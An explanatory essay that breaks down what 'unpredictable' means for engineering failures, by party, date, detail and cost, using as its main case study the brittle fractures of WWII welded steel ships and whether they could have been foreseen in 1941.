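# Unforeseen or unpredictable? How to judge failures of engineered systems, from welded steel ships to AI

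## What does it mean to call a failure unpredictable?

Engineered systems sometimes fail in ways their makers did not expect. A new alloy cracks in service, or a program deletes the wrong records. Afterwards people tend to disagree. Some call the failure unpredictable, meaning that nobody could have been ready for it, and others say it was predictable and somebody missed it. The remedy for a missed failure is better checking, while the remedy for one that nobody could have predicted is spare strength, alarms and lifeboats. Liability for damage often depends on the answer too. But "unpredictable" can mean several things, and people who argue over it are often defending claims that do not conflict.

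In an online exchange in April 2026, participants were comparing steel with large language models, the AI systems that generate text. Someone brought up the welded steel ships that broke in cold weather in the 1940s as a case of steel doing something wholly unexpected. One commenter argued that not knowing how steel behaves in the cold was an engineering failure and did not make steel unpredictable. Unpredictable steel, the commenter said, would serve well in two ships, crack in three, turn to gelatine in another and stay sound but go pink in the last.

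A second commenter replied that ignorance did make the steel unpredictable, or at least steel as shipbuilders used it. Had people fully understood the material, someone would have spotted the danger of brittle fracture, which is sudden breaking with almost no stretching beforehand. Nobody spotted it, so nobody predicted what the ships would do, and to ask whether anyone could have done so was an exercise in hindsight. (The same commenter thought language models predictable in theory, in the sense in which steel is.)

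Neither commenter said for whom the fractures were or were not predictable.

### By whom, when, in what detail, at what cost

Whether a failure is predictable depends on who is predicting, much as whether a shelf is within reach depends on who is reaching. Listeners can usually tell whose reach a speaker means, but they often cannot tell who is supposed to predict a failure. A claim that a failure is predictable is definite enough to be true or false only if it states who is to make the prediction, at what date, in how much detail, and with how much testing or computing.

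Predictability's dependence on a party is clearest in physics. Abbott, Calude and Svozil (2015), in *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics*, describe a predictor as an algorithm that uses information from a set of measuring devices and either predicts an experiment's outcome or withholds a prediction. An experiment is predictable for that set if some algorithm, using one of the devices, can make any required number of correct predictions over repeated runs and never a wrong one. In their example, a gunner who knows a cannonball's muzzle velocity and can fix the muzzle's position to within a centimetre works out the firing angle by trigonometry, and from the angle the landing place. For the same shot, a gunner who cannot know the angle to better than one degree can only give a vaguer answer. Their earlier paper, *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement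 outcomes* (2014), finds a similar dependence in the work of the philosopher Antony Eagle, who ties prediction to a particular agent and the theory that agent uses. With a ship or a bridge, the possible parties differ in what they have read and which instruments they own. The party might be the designer, the official who approved the drawings, the crew, or a specialist in another country who had never heard of the project.

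The date matters because knowledge grows. The state of knowledge at a date is what people had published by then, or what someone in a given position could have found out. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper on forecasting where AI systems will succeed and fail, starts its formal treatment from the observation that some phenomena look unpredictable until someone finds a pattern, through a new method or just more thought. Similarly, Abbott and colleagues point out that the gunner's one-degree limit is itself an assumption, since the equipment already in the room might measure the angle more finely in some way nobody has thought of. So a failure can become predictable without any change in the material.

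A date also fixes how far ahead the prediction has to reach. With a fixed limit on how precisely we can measure the starting position of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), we may well predict where it will be a moment later, but we will fail over a longer period. An engineer who hears a beam creak and clears the building has predicted the collapse, but too late to help the person who chose the beam.

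Most confusion arises over detail, so it helps to distinguish the kind of failure from the particular failure. The kind is a general type, such as steel breaking without stretching, while the particular failure is a single event, such as one ship breaking on one night. A highway engineer can be confident that ice will put cars in the ditch at a certain bend most winters without knowing which cars. The economist Friedrich Hayek drew much the same distinction for complex systems such as markets. He thought science could explain "not … the individual events but merely … the appearance of certain patterns" in these systems, as Econlib's *Theory and Method in Economic Science* quotes him, and he called the corresponding forecasts pattern predictions. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a study of Hayek's method, attributes this to certain general features of such a system, which recur whatever the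 values of the individual data, as long as the system's structure stays in place. Pattern predictions can still be refuted, as the engineer's would be if no car ever left the road at the icy bend.

Researchers disagree about whether a statistical forecast counts as a prediction. Abbott and colleagues require certainty about single outcomes and set statistical forecasts aside, arguing that even a high probability leaves some unpredictability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* instead accepts probabilities and scores them against what happens. The looser standard seems better for judging engineers, because a designer who knew that one hull in fifty would crack would have enough reason to change the steel, even without knowing which hull.

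The last item is cost, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds it into the definition. Take all the predictors that someone could construct within a budget *b* of data, computing power or time, and find the one with the smallest average error. That smallest error is the unpredictability of the system for that budget. In simplified notation:

$$Q_b = \min_{\hat{p} \in F_b} \mathbb{E}\,[\,S(\hat{p}, v)\,]$$

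Here *F_b* is the family of predictors the forecaster is able to use, *p̂* is the forecast from one of them, *v* is the outcome, and *S* is the penalty for the gap between forecast and outcome. The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars that perform equally well on average. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, so a simple formula with that single input predicts them well. The failures of two others depend on both the bends and the fog, so they are hard to predict for a forecaster who can use only one input but easy for one who can use two.

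Some error can remain however many resources go into a forecast. Suppose a coin has a 0.7 probability of landing heads, and a forecaster knows this exactly. The best forecast is 0.7. A standard way to measure error is to square the difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. The average error is then 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If the coin is truly random, more resources will not reduce this error.

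Writers who don't limit the resources allowed for making a prediction end up with very broad notions of predictability. On liability for harm done by AI, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes to ask whether the harm was predictable "by any available and conceivable diligent method", rather than whether the designers predicted it. "Available" and "conceivable" set different standards, because a method can be conceivable before it exists or has a price. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) deliberately adopts an extreme definition. He counts a physical system as predictable, roughly, if any technology allowed by the laws of physics could gather enough information, without destroying the system, to give accurate probabilities for its future behaviour, even if nobody could build that technology within the next thousand years. This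 definition is sensible for his essay, which is about free will, but useless for judging whether a shipyard could have predicted a failure.

The four items let us define the main terms. A failure is *unforeseen* if the people who designed, approved or operated the system did not predict it. It is *foreseeable* if a stated party could have predicted it at a stated date from the knowledge and tests then available at a reasonable cost. It is *predictable in principle* if it follows from the laws of nature and the full state of the system, whether or not anyone knows them. It is *unpredictable in principle* if nobody could usefully predict it, however much they knew and measured.

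Calling a failure "predictable in principle" is a weak claim. Aaronson points out that a believer can always maintain that God's encyclopedia lists every event in advance, and that a secular thinker can define the present state of the universe so broadly that it fixes the whole future. No observation could refute either of them. Someone who says after an accident that the physics made it inevitable may well be right, but that is no evidence about whether anyone was at fault.

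### Five grades of predictability

Several cases lie between "someone foresaw it" and "nobody ever could." The scale below has five grades, each stricter than the one above it.

| Grade | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Foreseen by someone | A tenant writes to the landlord that the loose stair will give way, and it does. |
| Derivable from knowledge in hand | A van jams under a bridge whose height is on a sign, while the van's own height is on the dashboard. |
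| Discoverable by an affordable test | A new cleaning fluid strips the varnish off a table, as a dab on the underside would have shown. |
| Predictable only with theory that came later | A comet surprised the people of 1531; with Newton's theory of gravity, Edmond Halley could predict its return. |
| Unpredictable in principle | Nobody can say when a given radioactive atom in a smoke alarm will decay. |

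A failure's grade is the highest one in the table that fits it for a given party, date, level of detail and budget, and changing any of these may change the grade. Every highway department knows enough to derive that ice will send cars off the bend, but in the autumn it could not work out which car will go off or on which morning.

One person can foresee a failure that another does not. The tenant foresaw that the stair would break, but a landlord who never opened the letter did not. The same thing happens when warnings from outsiders or junior staff go unheeded, and such cases also raise the question of who should have listened.

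The van driver had both numbers and did not compare them, whereas the owner of the table lacked a fact and would have had to find it out. If an easy test would have supplied that fact, the two look about equally careless. The more demanding the test, the better the excuse for not running it, but there is no natural cutoff for how demanding is too demanding. That depends on the stakes, since a day of trials is a lot to ask for a table but very little for a ship. People also need a reason to run a particular test, because there are endless things they could check. Most failures that are foreseeable in the sense defined above are of these two kinds, or are cases where a warning existed and the party in question could have come across it.

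The comet, unlike the atom, followed a pattern, but nobody in 1531 had the means to find it, so the two cases would have looked alike then. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* distinguishes whether an event is predictable in principle from whether anyone can know that it is, and the second question has no bearing on the first. A person who fails to find a pattern learns something about the methods tried so far, but perhaps not much about the event.

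For the atom, we have better evidence of unpredictability than a failed search for a pattern. Aaronson explains that experiments on pairs of entangled particles, repeated with growing rigour since the 1980s, indicate that no hidden pattern determines the results of quantum measurements. This conclusion depends on a few general assumptions, mainly that nothing done to one particle can influence its distant partner.

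Disorderly behaviour alone is much weaker evidence. Abbott and colleagues show this with a toy system that mathematicians class as chaotic. The system starts as an endless string of digits and loses its first digit at every step. An observer can predict the front digit after *k* steps by reading the first *k* + 1 digits of the original string, but has no basis for a prediction if they can read only the first *k*. The rule is trivial and involves no chance, so the only difficulty is how finely the observer can measure the starting state.

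### Where each commenter is right

The commenter who spoke of an engineering failure is right about the bottom of the scale. Unlike the decay of an atom, the fractures had a regular cause, which was at work whether or not anybody had noticed it. According to the welding research organisation TWI, investigators later traced the fractures to notches in steels that were notch sensitive at the ships' operating temperatures, meaning that the steels tended to break in a brittle way wherever there was a crack, a sharp corner or a flaw.

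The gelatine example is less helpful than it looks because it mixes the two levels of detail. Steel that holds in some ships and cracks in others shows only scatter among particular failures. Real steel does this, as the second commenter observed. Its hidden flaws vary in size, and not every ship cracked. Only gelatine or pink hulls would count against the regularity of steel, because they would be new kinds of behaviour with no pattern behind them.

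Calling the fractures an engineering failure also requires showing that people in the shipbuilders' position could have derived them from existing knowledge, or discovered them with an affordable test, before committing to the design. It isn't enough that the fractures followed a regular pattern. The comet of 1531 followed a regular orbit, but nobody blames the astronomers of the day for failing to predict it.

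The second commenter is right about the top of the scale if the historical record confirms that no one, including the builders, foresaw the fractures. But it does not follow that the fractures were unpredictable. Nobody predicted that the van would jam, either. If someone would have identified the danger given a full understanding of steel, it follows only that the understanding was incomplete or that nobody applied it. Those two situations get different grades, and the commenter gave no reason for choosing one over the other.

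So the two commenters could agree on every fact they mentioned and still disagree about the three middle grades, for which neither offered any evidence. The second commenter noticed that a question remained, but set it aside as hindsight. Caution is reasonable here because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning of it than one would have before. Still, a question people ask afterwards can be about what was possible beforehand. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a delivery robot that fails to bring its parcel, where the important question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, not whether anyone can now explain it. Some of the evidence, such as the year a test result was published or the price of repeating the test, does not depend on anyone's memory of what had seemed likely.

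## Why did welded steel ships break in cold weather?

To judge who could have predicted the ship fractures, we need to know what caused them. The tanker *Schenectady* is a good first case because neither rough seas nor enemy action contributed to its fracture.

On 16 January 1943 the ship, which was 152 metres long and had finished its sea trials a few days earlier, lay at the builder's dock in Portland, Oregon. The air was about −3°C, the harbour water was about 4°C, and the winds were light. At 11 pm, according to TWI, the hull broke nearly in two with a bang that could be heard a mile away. The fracture went through the deck, the sides, the lengthwise bulkheads (the walls that divide the inside of the hull) and the girders along the bottom. Only the bottom plating held. It acted as a hinge, and the middle of the ship rose clear of the water, so the hull did not flood.

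A floating ship bends a little even in calm water, because its weight and the upward push of the water do not match at every point along its length. The *Schenectady* was bending with its ends down, which stretched the deck. The calculated stress there was 68 newtons per square millimetre (N/mm²), a nominal figure that leaves out local effects and was low by the standards of the day. *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships* (Williams and Ellinger, 1949) gives the purchasing rules for most of the steel it examined from such hulls. The steel had to have a breaking strength of at least 58,000 pounds per square inch (about 400 N/mm²) and a yield point, the stress at which it starts to stretch permanently, of at least half its breaking strength. The calculated stress in the deck was therefore about a third of the stress at which the weakest acceptable plate would have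 started to yield.

The crack began at a defective weld, where a detail of the design already concentrated the stress. Investigators put part of the blame on poor welding procedures. But a bad weld explains only why the deck cracked at that spot, not why the crack spread through plate after plate at such a low stress. Two months later a sister ship, the *Esso Manhattan*, broke in two at the entrance to New York harbour in a very moderate sea.

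### Cold and notches

Steel can break in two ways. In a ductile fracture, layers within the metal's crystals slip over one another, so the piece stretches and thins before it breaks, which absorbs a lot of energy. In a brittle fracture, the crystals split along flat planes, which takes very little energy. Cold makes slipping harder but has much less effect on splitting. Each steel therefore changes from ductile to brittle fracture as it cools through a particular range of temperatures, known as its transition temperature.

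A notch raises that temperature range, so steel that would stretch if smooth may split at the same temperature. Stress concentrates at the tip of the notch, and the surrounding metal keeps the tip from thinning. People use this concentration of stress when they score glass before snapping it or perforate a sheet of stamps.

The same piece of steel can be very ductile or very brittle, depending on how it is tested. Williams and Ellinger tested steel from an anchor that had broken in a storm. When they pulled smooth bars cut from its shank, the bars stretched by half their length before breaking. This is excellent ductility, and the steel would easily have passed if this had been the only test. But notched bars from the same anchor broke in a completely brittle way when struck at room temperature. At the boiling point of water, a notched bar from the same part of the anchor absorbed about six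 times as much energy.

Welded ships had many notches. Some were part of the design, such as the square corners of cargo hatches, openings for ladders, and stiffening bars that ended abruptly. Others were made during construction, such as welds that did not reach the middle of the joint. Williams and Ellinger traced every fracture they examined to a notch of one kind or the other.

Fabrication could also make the steel next to a notch more brittle. Bars cut from beside flame-cut edges absorbed up to 48 per cent less energy than bars from the middle of the same plates. A welder who briefly touched an electrode to a plate could leave a small crater surrounded by similarly brittle steel, and several fractures began at such craters. Bending plates cold also made them more brittle. Stretching one steel by only 2 per cent and then holding it at the boiling point of water for two hours raised its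 transition temperature from 66°F to 112°F (19°C to 44°C).

The circumstances of the fractures fit this account. Most occurred between 30°F and 40°F (about −1°C to 4°C), and the warmest fracture that Williams and Ellinger could confirm began at 56°F (13°C). The sea made less difference than one might expect, since their cases range from calm water in port to heavy storms. Age also made little difference, since one ship had been afloat for a minute and another for more than seventeen years. The hulls had not worn out from fatigue, in which repeated loading makes a crack grow slowly. Fatigue leaves characteristic marks on the broken surface, and Williams and Ellinger never found those marks in a fractured hull plate.

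### How long a crack has to be

The wartime fractures gave a strong push to the study of cracks, and the field that grew out of it, fracture mechanics, supplies a formula that ties crack, stress and steel together:

$$K = \sigma\sqrt{\pi a}$$

The formula describes a crack that goes right through a wide plate, at right angles to the pull. Here *σ* is the stress in the plate away from the crack, and *a* is half the crack's length. *K*, the stress intensity, measures how severely the crack loads the steel at its two tips. The crack starts to run when *K* reaches the steel's toughness, *K_c*, which drops as the steel cools through its transition. Solving for *a* gives the critical half-length:

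$$a = \frac{1}{\pi}\left(\frac{K_c}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

Engineers usually give toughness in MPa√m, where one MPa equals one N/mm². At the *Schenectady*'s stress of 68 N/mm² and a toughness of 100 MPa√m, the critical half-length is (100/68)²/π, or about 0.69 metres. The table compares this length with those for a more brittle steel, first at the same stress and then at three times that stress, as might occur beside a sharp corner.

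| Toughness (MPa√m, illustrative) | Stress (N/mm²) | Critical half-length *a* | Whole crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 | about 690 mm | about 1.4 m |
| 30 | 68 | about 62 mm | about 12 cm |
| 30 | 204 | about 7 mm | about 14 mm |

The toughness values are round numbers for illustration, not measurements of wartime plate, so only the comparison between rows matters. In the first row, the deck would survive any crack small enough for a sailor to step over without noticing, while in the last, a flaw the width of a fingernail would break it. The difference is so large because the formula squares both toughness and stress, so cutting the toughness to a third or tripling the stress cuts the critical length to a ninth.

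The stress in the last row occurs only close to the corner and falls off further away. It could start a crack running from a small flaw, but whether the crack continues depends on the stress and the steel further along.

Williams and Ellinger describe cracks of about this size, roughly an inch (25 mm) long, at the corners of the ladder openings on both sides of a Liberty ship, the standard American wartime cargo vessel. A crack of length *a* at the edge of a plate behaves roughly like a central crack of half-length *a*, so by the formula these cracks would be harmless in the first two rows of the table and dangerous in the third.

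The formula also explains why old cracks in a hull can suddenly spread. In December 1948 the tanker *Capitan* broke in two while under tow from Savannah to Baltimore. Williams and Meyerson (1949), in *Investigation of Fracture in the T1 Tanker Capitan*, traced the fracture to one of several small cracks in a steel moulding along the top edge of the hull. Corrosion in the cracks indicated that they were old, and the bent steel around them suggested that the ship had once bumped against a pier or something similar. On the day of the fracture the air temperature fell from 69°F (about 21°C) at noon to about 35°F (2°C) near midnight, and the sea turned rough. The old cracks need not have grown before the fracture, because the cold lowered the toughness of the steel around them while the waves raised the stress. The cold probably raised the stress too, because the exposed top edge of the hull was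 shrinking faster than the plating below, which warm sea water was heating.

### Why the cracks kept going

A hull with a short crack is still usable, but ships broke in two because the cracks did not stop. Under a steady load, the stress intensity factor, *K*, grows with the square root of the crack's length, so doubling the length raises *K* by about 41 per cent. A running crack also loads the steel ahead of it very suddenly, and sudden loading makes a notch-sensitive steel more brittle.

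Brittle fractures can start at surprisingly low stress. In *Static Brittle-Fracture Initiation at Net Stress 40% of Yield*, Mylonas, Drucker and Brunton (1958) reported fractures that began under a steady load at 40% of the yield stress. A crack needs even less stress to keep spreading. A diagram by the metallurgist Pellini puts the lower limit for propagation at 5,000 to 8,000 pounds per square inch, or roughly 35 to 55 N/mm². The stress in the *Schenectady*'s deck was above that limit while the ship lay at the dock.

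In a riveted hull, each plate is a separate piece of steel, so a crack that reaches the edge of one plate has to start again in the next. Welding joins the plates into one continuous sheet, and the University of Kiel's *The Liberty Ships* describes cracks running long distances straight through the welded seams. Of the 48 ships whose plates Williams and Ellinger discuss, five broke completely in two and five more fractured right across the main deck or the bottom, largely because small cracks had passed from plate to plate. Whether welding made ships more dangerous overall is a separate and disputed question.

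One of the repairs also tested how cracks spread. Shipyards cut a lengthwise slot in the deck or the upper side plating and riveted a strap over it to carry load across the gap. The slots were very effective at stopping fractures. If cracks had spread mainly because each broken plate shifted its load onto its neighbours, a slot should have made little difference, since the neighbours would still have had to take the load. Williams and Ellinger inferred that a crack spreads mainly because its tip is a sharp notch that moves forward with it, and that it stops when it meets a break in the steel.

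### The Board's count

In April 1943 the Secretary of the Navy appointed a Board, chaired by Rear Admiral Harvey P. Johnson of the Coast Guard, to investigate the design and construction of welded merchant ships (U.S. Coast Guard, *Investigation of Welded Vessels*, 1945). The Board's 1946 final report covers 4,694 welded steel merchant ships over the four years to March 1946. About one in five of them, 970 ships, had fractures that needed repair (Siewert, Manahan and colleagues, *The History and Importance of Impact Testing*, 1999). Many of the repairs could wait until the next port, but eight fractures were so severe that crews had to abandon their ships at sea.

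Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser’s WWII ship quality*, an essay defending the builder of the *Schenectady*, adds two figures from the Board. Only 25 ships, about one in 190, fractured completely across the main deck or the bottom, and structural failures killed 26 people. The essay cites these figures as evidence that the fleet was safe. That may be a fair reading of the deaths for a wartime fleet, but one hull in five cracked, so it is hard to call the material sound.

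Popular accounts give other totals, such as nearly 1,500 fractures or a dozen ships broken in half. The totals differ partly because people count different things. Williams and Ellinger mention 132 major casualties and more than 1,300 lesser ones between November 1942 and March 1946, but one ship could have several casualties. They also count at least 15 ships that broke in two or were total losses, over a period that continues to June 1947. The Board's figures are better for judging the risk to any one ship, because the Board counted ships and stated the size of the fleet.

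The Board traced the fractures to notches in notch-sensitive steel. It said the purchasing specifications of the time were "not sufficiently selective to exclude" such steel. The specifications called for two tests, pulling a smooth bar until it broke and bending a cold one. Neither test includes a notch, so neither could have picked out the anchor steel described above.

### Where cracks began and where they stopped

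The evidence about the steel comes mostly from the broken plates. In November 1943 the Coast Guard instructed that samples of any fractured steel removed during repairs be sent to the National Bureau of Standards, the American government's measurement laboratory, where Williams and Ellinger worked. By mid-1947 the Bureau had steel from 60 ships, and it obtained reasonably complete results for 72 plates.

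Brittle fractures in ship plate leave a herringbone pattern along the broken edge, and the pattern points back to where the crack began. (The Bureau had reproduced the same pattern many years earlier, while investigating the failure of an aircraft part.) Williams and Ellinger used the pattern to sort the plates into those where a crack began, those it passed through, and those where it stopped.

They then put the plates through the Charpy test, in which a pendulum breaks a small notched bar and the machine measures how much energy the bar absorbs. They usually broke four bars at each temperature. The bars first spent at least twenty minutes in a bath of water or, for the colder tests, water and antifreeze chilled with dry ice. For each plate, they plotted energy against temperature and took the transition temperature as the point where the curve crossed 15 foot-pounds. That is about 20 joules,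 roughly the energy of a two-kilogram weight that has fallen one metre.

Average energy absorbed at the temperature of the ship's fracture differed clearly between the groups:

| Plate thickness | Plates where cracks began | Plates where cracks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| ¾ inch (19 mm) or more | 7.0 ft-lb | 11.0 ft-lb |
| Less than ¾ inch | 5.9 ft-lb | 12.2 ft-lb |

The thinner plates in which cracks began had an average transition temperature of 112°F (44°C), compared with 53°F (12°C) for those in which cracks stopped. No plate in which a fracture began had a transition temperature below 69°F (21°C), except one that an underwater explosion had cracked. A ship with such plates was colder than its steel's transition temperature on most days of the year, in most of the waters it sailed.

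One ship allowed an unusually direct comparison between a plate that cracked and an adjoining plate that did not. The crack began in a faulty weld between them, then entered one plate and ran almost parallel to the joint, a few inches from the other plate. At 42°F (6°C), the temperature when the fracture occurred, steel from the cracked plate absorbed 13.0 foot-pounds of energy, compared with 25.4 for steel from the intact plate. The intact plate also had the lowest transition temperature of all the ship plates in the study.

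The ordinary measures of quality did not separate the groups. The fractured plates would probably have passed the strength tests in force when the yards bought them, and their crystal structure looked normal for commercial steel. No single chemical element had a marked effect. The ratio of manganese to carbon came closest to separating the better plates from the worse. If buyers had insisted on at least 1.8 times as much manganese as carbon, they would have rejected 24 of the 36 plates with the higher transition temperatures, but also 12 of the 36 better ones.

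The study has limits. The groups overlap, and Williams and Ellinger point out that they did not know the forces on any plate when it broke. Nearly all the plates also came from damaged areas of ships that had cracked. So the results show which plates within those ships were more likely to start a crack, but not how their steel compared with that of the four ships in five that did not crack. The difference may have been small. In its May 1943 report on the *Schenectady*'s steel, the Bureau told the Coast Guard that most hot-rolled steels are notch sensitive at low temperatures.

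The plate study uses 15 foot-pounds to mark the transition because experience supports the figure and the boiler code already has it as a minimum. Siewert and colleagues credit the study with establishing 15 foot-pounds as a minimum requirement for toughness, but it recommends only that specifications include "some criterion of notch sensitivity." Pellini explains that such limits came from matching energy readings to the temperatures at which ships had or had not failed. By the early 1950s engineers were using 15 foot-pounds as a reference for ship steel, but TWI notes that steels with different alloying or heat treatment turned out to need higher values.

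In Britain, Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge University, came to the same view of the steel. She investigated the fractures during the war and showed that ship plate becomes brittle below a critical temperature. She attributed the failures to this property rather than to welding itself. She also devised a test, now known as the Tipper test, to help check that ship steel was sound.

Some of the fractures did start in welds, though some popular versions of her result overstate it by claiming otherwise. Half the fractures in T2 tankers, the *Schenectady*'s type, began in welds that had nothing to do with a sharp corner in the design. In the Bureau's more varied sample, most cracks began at structural notches where welding was not the main contributor. A bad weld could provide the flaw, but whether that flaw could destroy the ship depended on the condition of the steel.

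### The remedies

The first proposals came within months and dealt with notches. The Bureau's report of May 1943 recommended better welding methods, a careful order of welding, and curves in place of angles wherever the structure changed shape. In August, after examining the *Esso Manhattan*, the Bureau suggested building in something to stop cracks, since some defective welds were likely in any vessel, and the riveted straps followed. The Bureau addressed the steel last, in June 1945, when it called the ordinary pulling test wholly inadequate for inspecting steel before purchase because the test gave no indication of notch sensitivity.

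Better specifications could not help ships already built. The Ship Structure Committee, the body of American agencies that took over the research after the war, admitted in its letter on the *Capitan* that straps and riveted girders were "only a defensive solution", but it knew of no other for existing ships.

The number of fractures nevertheless fell steeply. Siewert and colleagues report more than 130 a month in March 1944 and fewer than five in March 1946, although the fleet had grown from 2,600 to 4,400 ships. The monthly rate fell from about one fracture for every 20 ships to less than one for every 800. Both figures are for March, so the season does not explain the difference. Peace may explain some of it, since ships no longer had to sail with wartime loads and on wartime routes. Nobody can say how much each remedy contributed, because wartime pressure left no time to document their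 effects separately.

Brittle fractures continued to occur in ships. The Ship Structure Committee's *Ship Fracture Mechanisms Investigation* (1990) describes 16 more recent cases of cracking, from minor damage to the failure of whole hulls. It gives three ways to protect a structure: provide other paths for the load if one part fails, build in barriers that stop a crack, or choose a metal in which a fast crack cannot spread at the stresses the design allows. The *Schenectady* had no crack barrier across its deck, and its builders had chosen a steel with a good record in riveted ships.

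## Could the ship fractures have been predicted in 1941?

The first Liberty ship was launched in September 1941, when the yards had not yet ordered most of the plate for the fleet that followed, so a prediction made that year could still have changed the steel, the design or both.

To predict the kind of failure, someone had to accept that ship plate that stretches well in ordinary tests can break at a notch without stretching, that this can happen in weather ships often meet, and that the crack can then run across a hull under an ordinary load. By 1941 researchers had published plenty of evidence about notches, a fair amount about cold, and very little about how far a crack would run in a large structure.

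### Notches and cold

Nineteenth-century engineers tested railway steel by dropping weights on smooth bars, and ductile bars often just bent. In 1892 the researcher Le Chatelier began to notch the bars first, and some steels that bent when smooth snapped when notched, according to Siewert and colleagues' history of impact testing. In 1902 a committee of the American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM) listed more than 100 recent papers on impact testing from the United States, France and Germany. In one of them, the engineer Russell described a pendulum machine much like the one later used in the Charpy test and gave the results of over 700 tests on common construction materials.

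The most useful early result for buyers of steel was that steels with equal results in the pulling test can behave differently at a notch. Hoyt (1956), in *Notched-Bar Testing*, credits the German Society for Testing Materials with showing this in a series of tests published in 1907, contrary to what many engineers assumed. The rules for ship steel did not reflect the finding. Marine Review's *Comparison of Testing Requirements for Steel* (1909) lists a pulling test and a bending test for ship plates, the same two that the Board investigating the wartime fractures found inadequate 37 years later.

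Evidence about cold took longer to build up. *The Notched Bar Impact Test*, a British naval engineering paper, describes the transition temperature and reports that in hot-rolled carbon steels, which include ship plate, it is sometimes at about air temperature, so a difference of a few degrees in the test shop can decide the result. The paper offers this as an explanation for why machine parts fail in very cold weather. The paper is undated, but it cites a specification of the British Engineering Standards Association, which was renamed in 1931, so it is probably at least ten years older than the first Liberty ship.

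Other work supported this conclusion. *The Effect of Low Temperatures upon the Impact Resistance of Steel Castings*, a Canadian study of 1930, reports that untreated castings at −40°F (−40°C) might keep only a third to a half of their room-temperature impact resistance. In August 1941 ASTM published *Impact Resistance and Tensile Properties of Metals at Subatmospheric Temperatures*, which H. W. Gillett prepared for its joint committee with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. It followed a summary of the subject in 1931 and a round-table discussion in 1939. However, the demand for this knowledge came from low-temperature engineering, not from shipyards.

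Some entries on the list are weaker evidence than they appear. Many early experimenters tested at a single temperature and did not record it, so their results show little about the effect of cold, and results from castings may not apply to rolled plate. Still, anyone who had read the naval paper knew that ordinary steel might be brittle at a notch on a cold day.

### Structures that had already broken

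Shank (1953), in *A Critical Survey of Brittle Fracture in Carbon Plate Steel Structures*, studied 64 failures of structures other than ships, along with failures in gas pipelines. The structures included tanks, bridges, pressure vessels, power shovels and a smokestack, some riveted and some welded. Shank traced such failures back to at least 1879, though Boyd (1955), in *Brittle Fracture Problems in Steel Construction*, cites the same review for cases as far back as 1886. The great majority apparently occurred under a steady load, and every fracture seems to have started at a discontinuity in the shape of the steel. Where anyone had tested the plate, its Charpy values were generally low at the temperature of the failure. Shank concluded that these failures and the ship fractures were the same phenomenon.

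Engineers in 1941 did not have this survey. Shank undertook it after the war because no one had compiled the other failures as researchers had compiled those of the ships. An engineer before the war would have come across the cases one at a time, often explained in some other way. Boyd wrote that brittle fracture had been with engineers for many years "whether they have realised it or not", and thought that most cases had probably never reached the public.

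The Boston molasses tank shows how such a case could be mistaken for another kind of failure. In January 1919 the tank burst, and 2.3 million gallons of molasses killed 21 people. Mayville, a structural and metallurgical engineer, writes in *The Great Boston Molasses Tank Failure of 1919* that the court's auditor found the operator liable after a three-year trial. Almost a century after the accident, Mayville concluded that the walls were at least 50 per cent too thin and that the steel was brittle because it contained little manganese (reported in Claims Journal's *1919 Boston Molasses Disaster Due to Inadequate Tank*, 2015). The thin walls were enough to explain the burst, so an engineer who looked no further would have learned to make tank walls thicker, but not that brittle steel could also endanger ships.

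The closest precedent among ships is the *Western Reserve*, a 300-foot steel freighter that broke in two on Lake Superior on 30 August 1892, when it was two years old. One person survived. The hull was riveted, so if brittle steel caused the break, the danger did not depend on welding and was half a century old by 1941.

But the cause remains unproven. Marine Review, a Cleveland trade paper, reported nine days later that the mill had tested the steel to the rules of Lloyd's, the British classification society, and that half a dozen or more similar steamers had shown signs of breaking in the same way. It blamed owners who ran big ships without cargo in all weather. McHugh (2002), in *Investigating the Life and Loss of the Western Reserve*, calls inferior steel the more accepted explanation but thinks a design flaw is also plausible, and suggests that testing a piece of the plating might settle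 the matter. Great Lakes Vessel History treats the steel's brittleness as established, but the evidence is not strong enough for that. The ship also broke in August, when cold is a less obvious cause than it was in Portland in January.

One man, a foreman named Thomas Fitzgerald, did give a warning while the ship was being built. He asked the yard's superintendent for sturdier material and better workmen, and pointed to an earlier ship from the same yard whose deck beams had broken. The yard dismissed him. Fitzgerald may well have foreseen that the ship would fail, but he asked for stronger construction, and a thicker plate of the same steel is no less brittle.

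### The Belgian bridges

The welded bridges in Belgium are much better evidence, because they were recent, famous and undoubtedly brittle. According to Espion's *The Vierendeel Bridge at its Heyday*, Belgium built 50 road bridges between 1932 and 1937 using the Vierendeel girder, which has upright posts but no diagonals. Five were partly welded and 45 were fully welded. Contractors had offered welding as a cheaper alternative to rivets, and on the first bridge it saved a fifth of the steel. As early as 1936, Belgian engineers told an international congress that the welds had caused severe distortion and even cracks as they cooled and shrank, and that some of the cracks had appeared in the workshop.

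Early on 14 March 1938, the bridge at Hasselt, with a span of 74.5 metres, fell into the Albert Canal after standing for about two years. Engineers from several countries examined the pieces and were astonished that the steel had not thinned at all before it broke. Within weeks Eugène François, a respected consulting engineer, published a paper admitting that neither metallurgists nor engineers knew the cause. More than 40 papers on the collapse appeared within a year. In January 1940 two more of the bridges cracked suddenly, and a third probably did so the same winter.

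The bridge had passed a load test, with 200 tons according to New Zealand's *Evening Star* (1938) and more than 600 according to the Belgian welding institute BIL's *Expositie over kanaalbrug in Hasselt* (2018). Passing showed only that no crack was ready to spread on the day of the test. The *Evening Star* also reported that a tram was crossing when the bridge broke, whereas Espion writes that the bridges failed under their own weight alone. Whether or not the *Evening Star*'s brief report was accurate, it shows that the news had reached New Zealand by May 1938, so an American shipbuilder could hardly have claimed that the accident was obscure.

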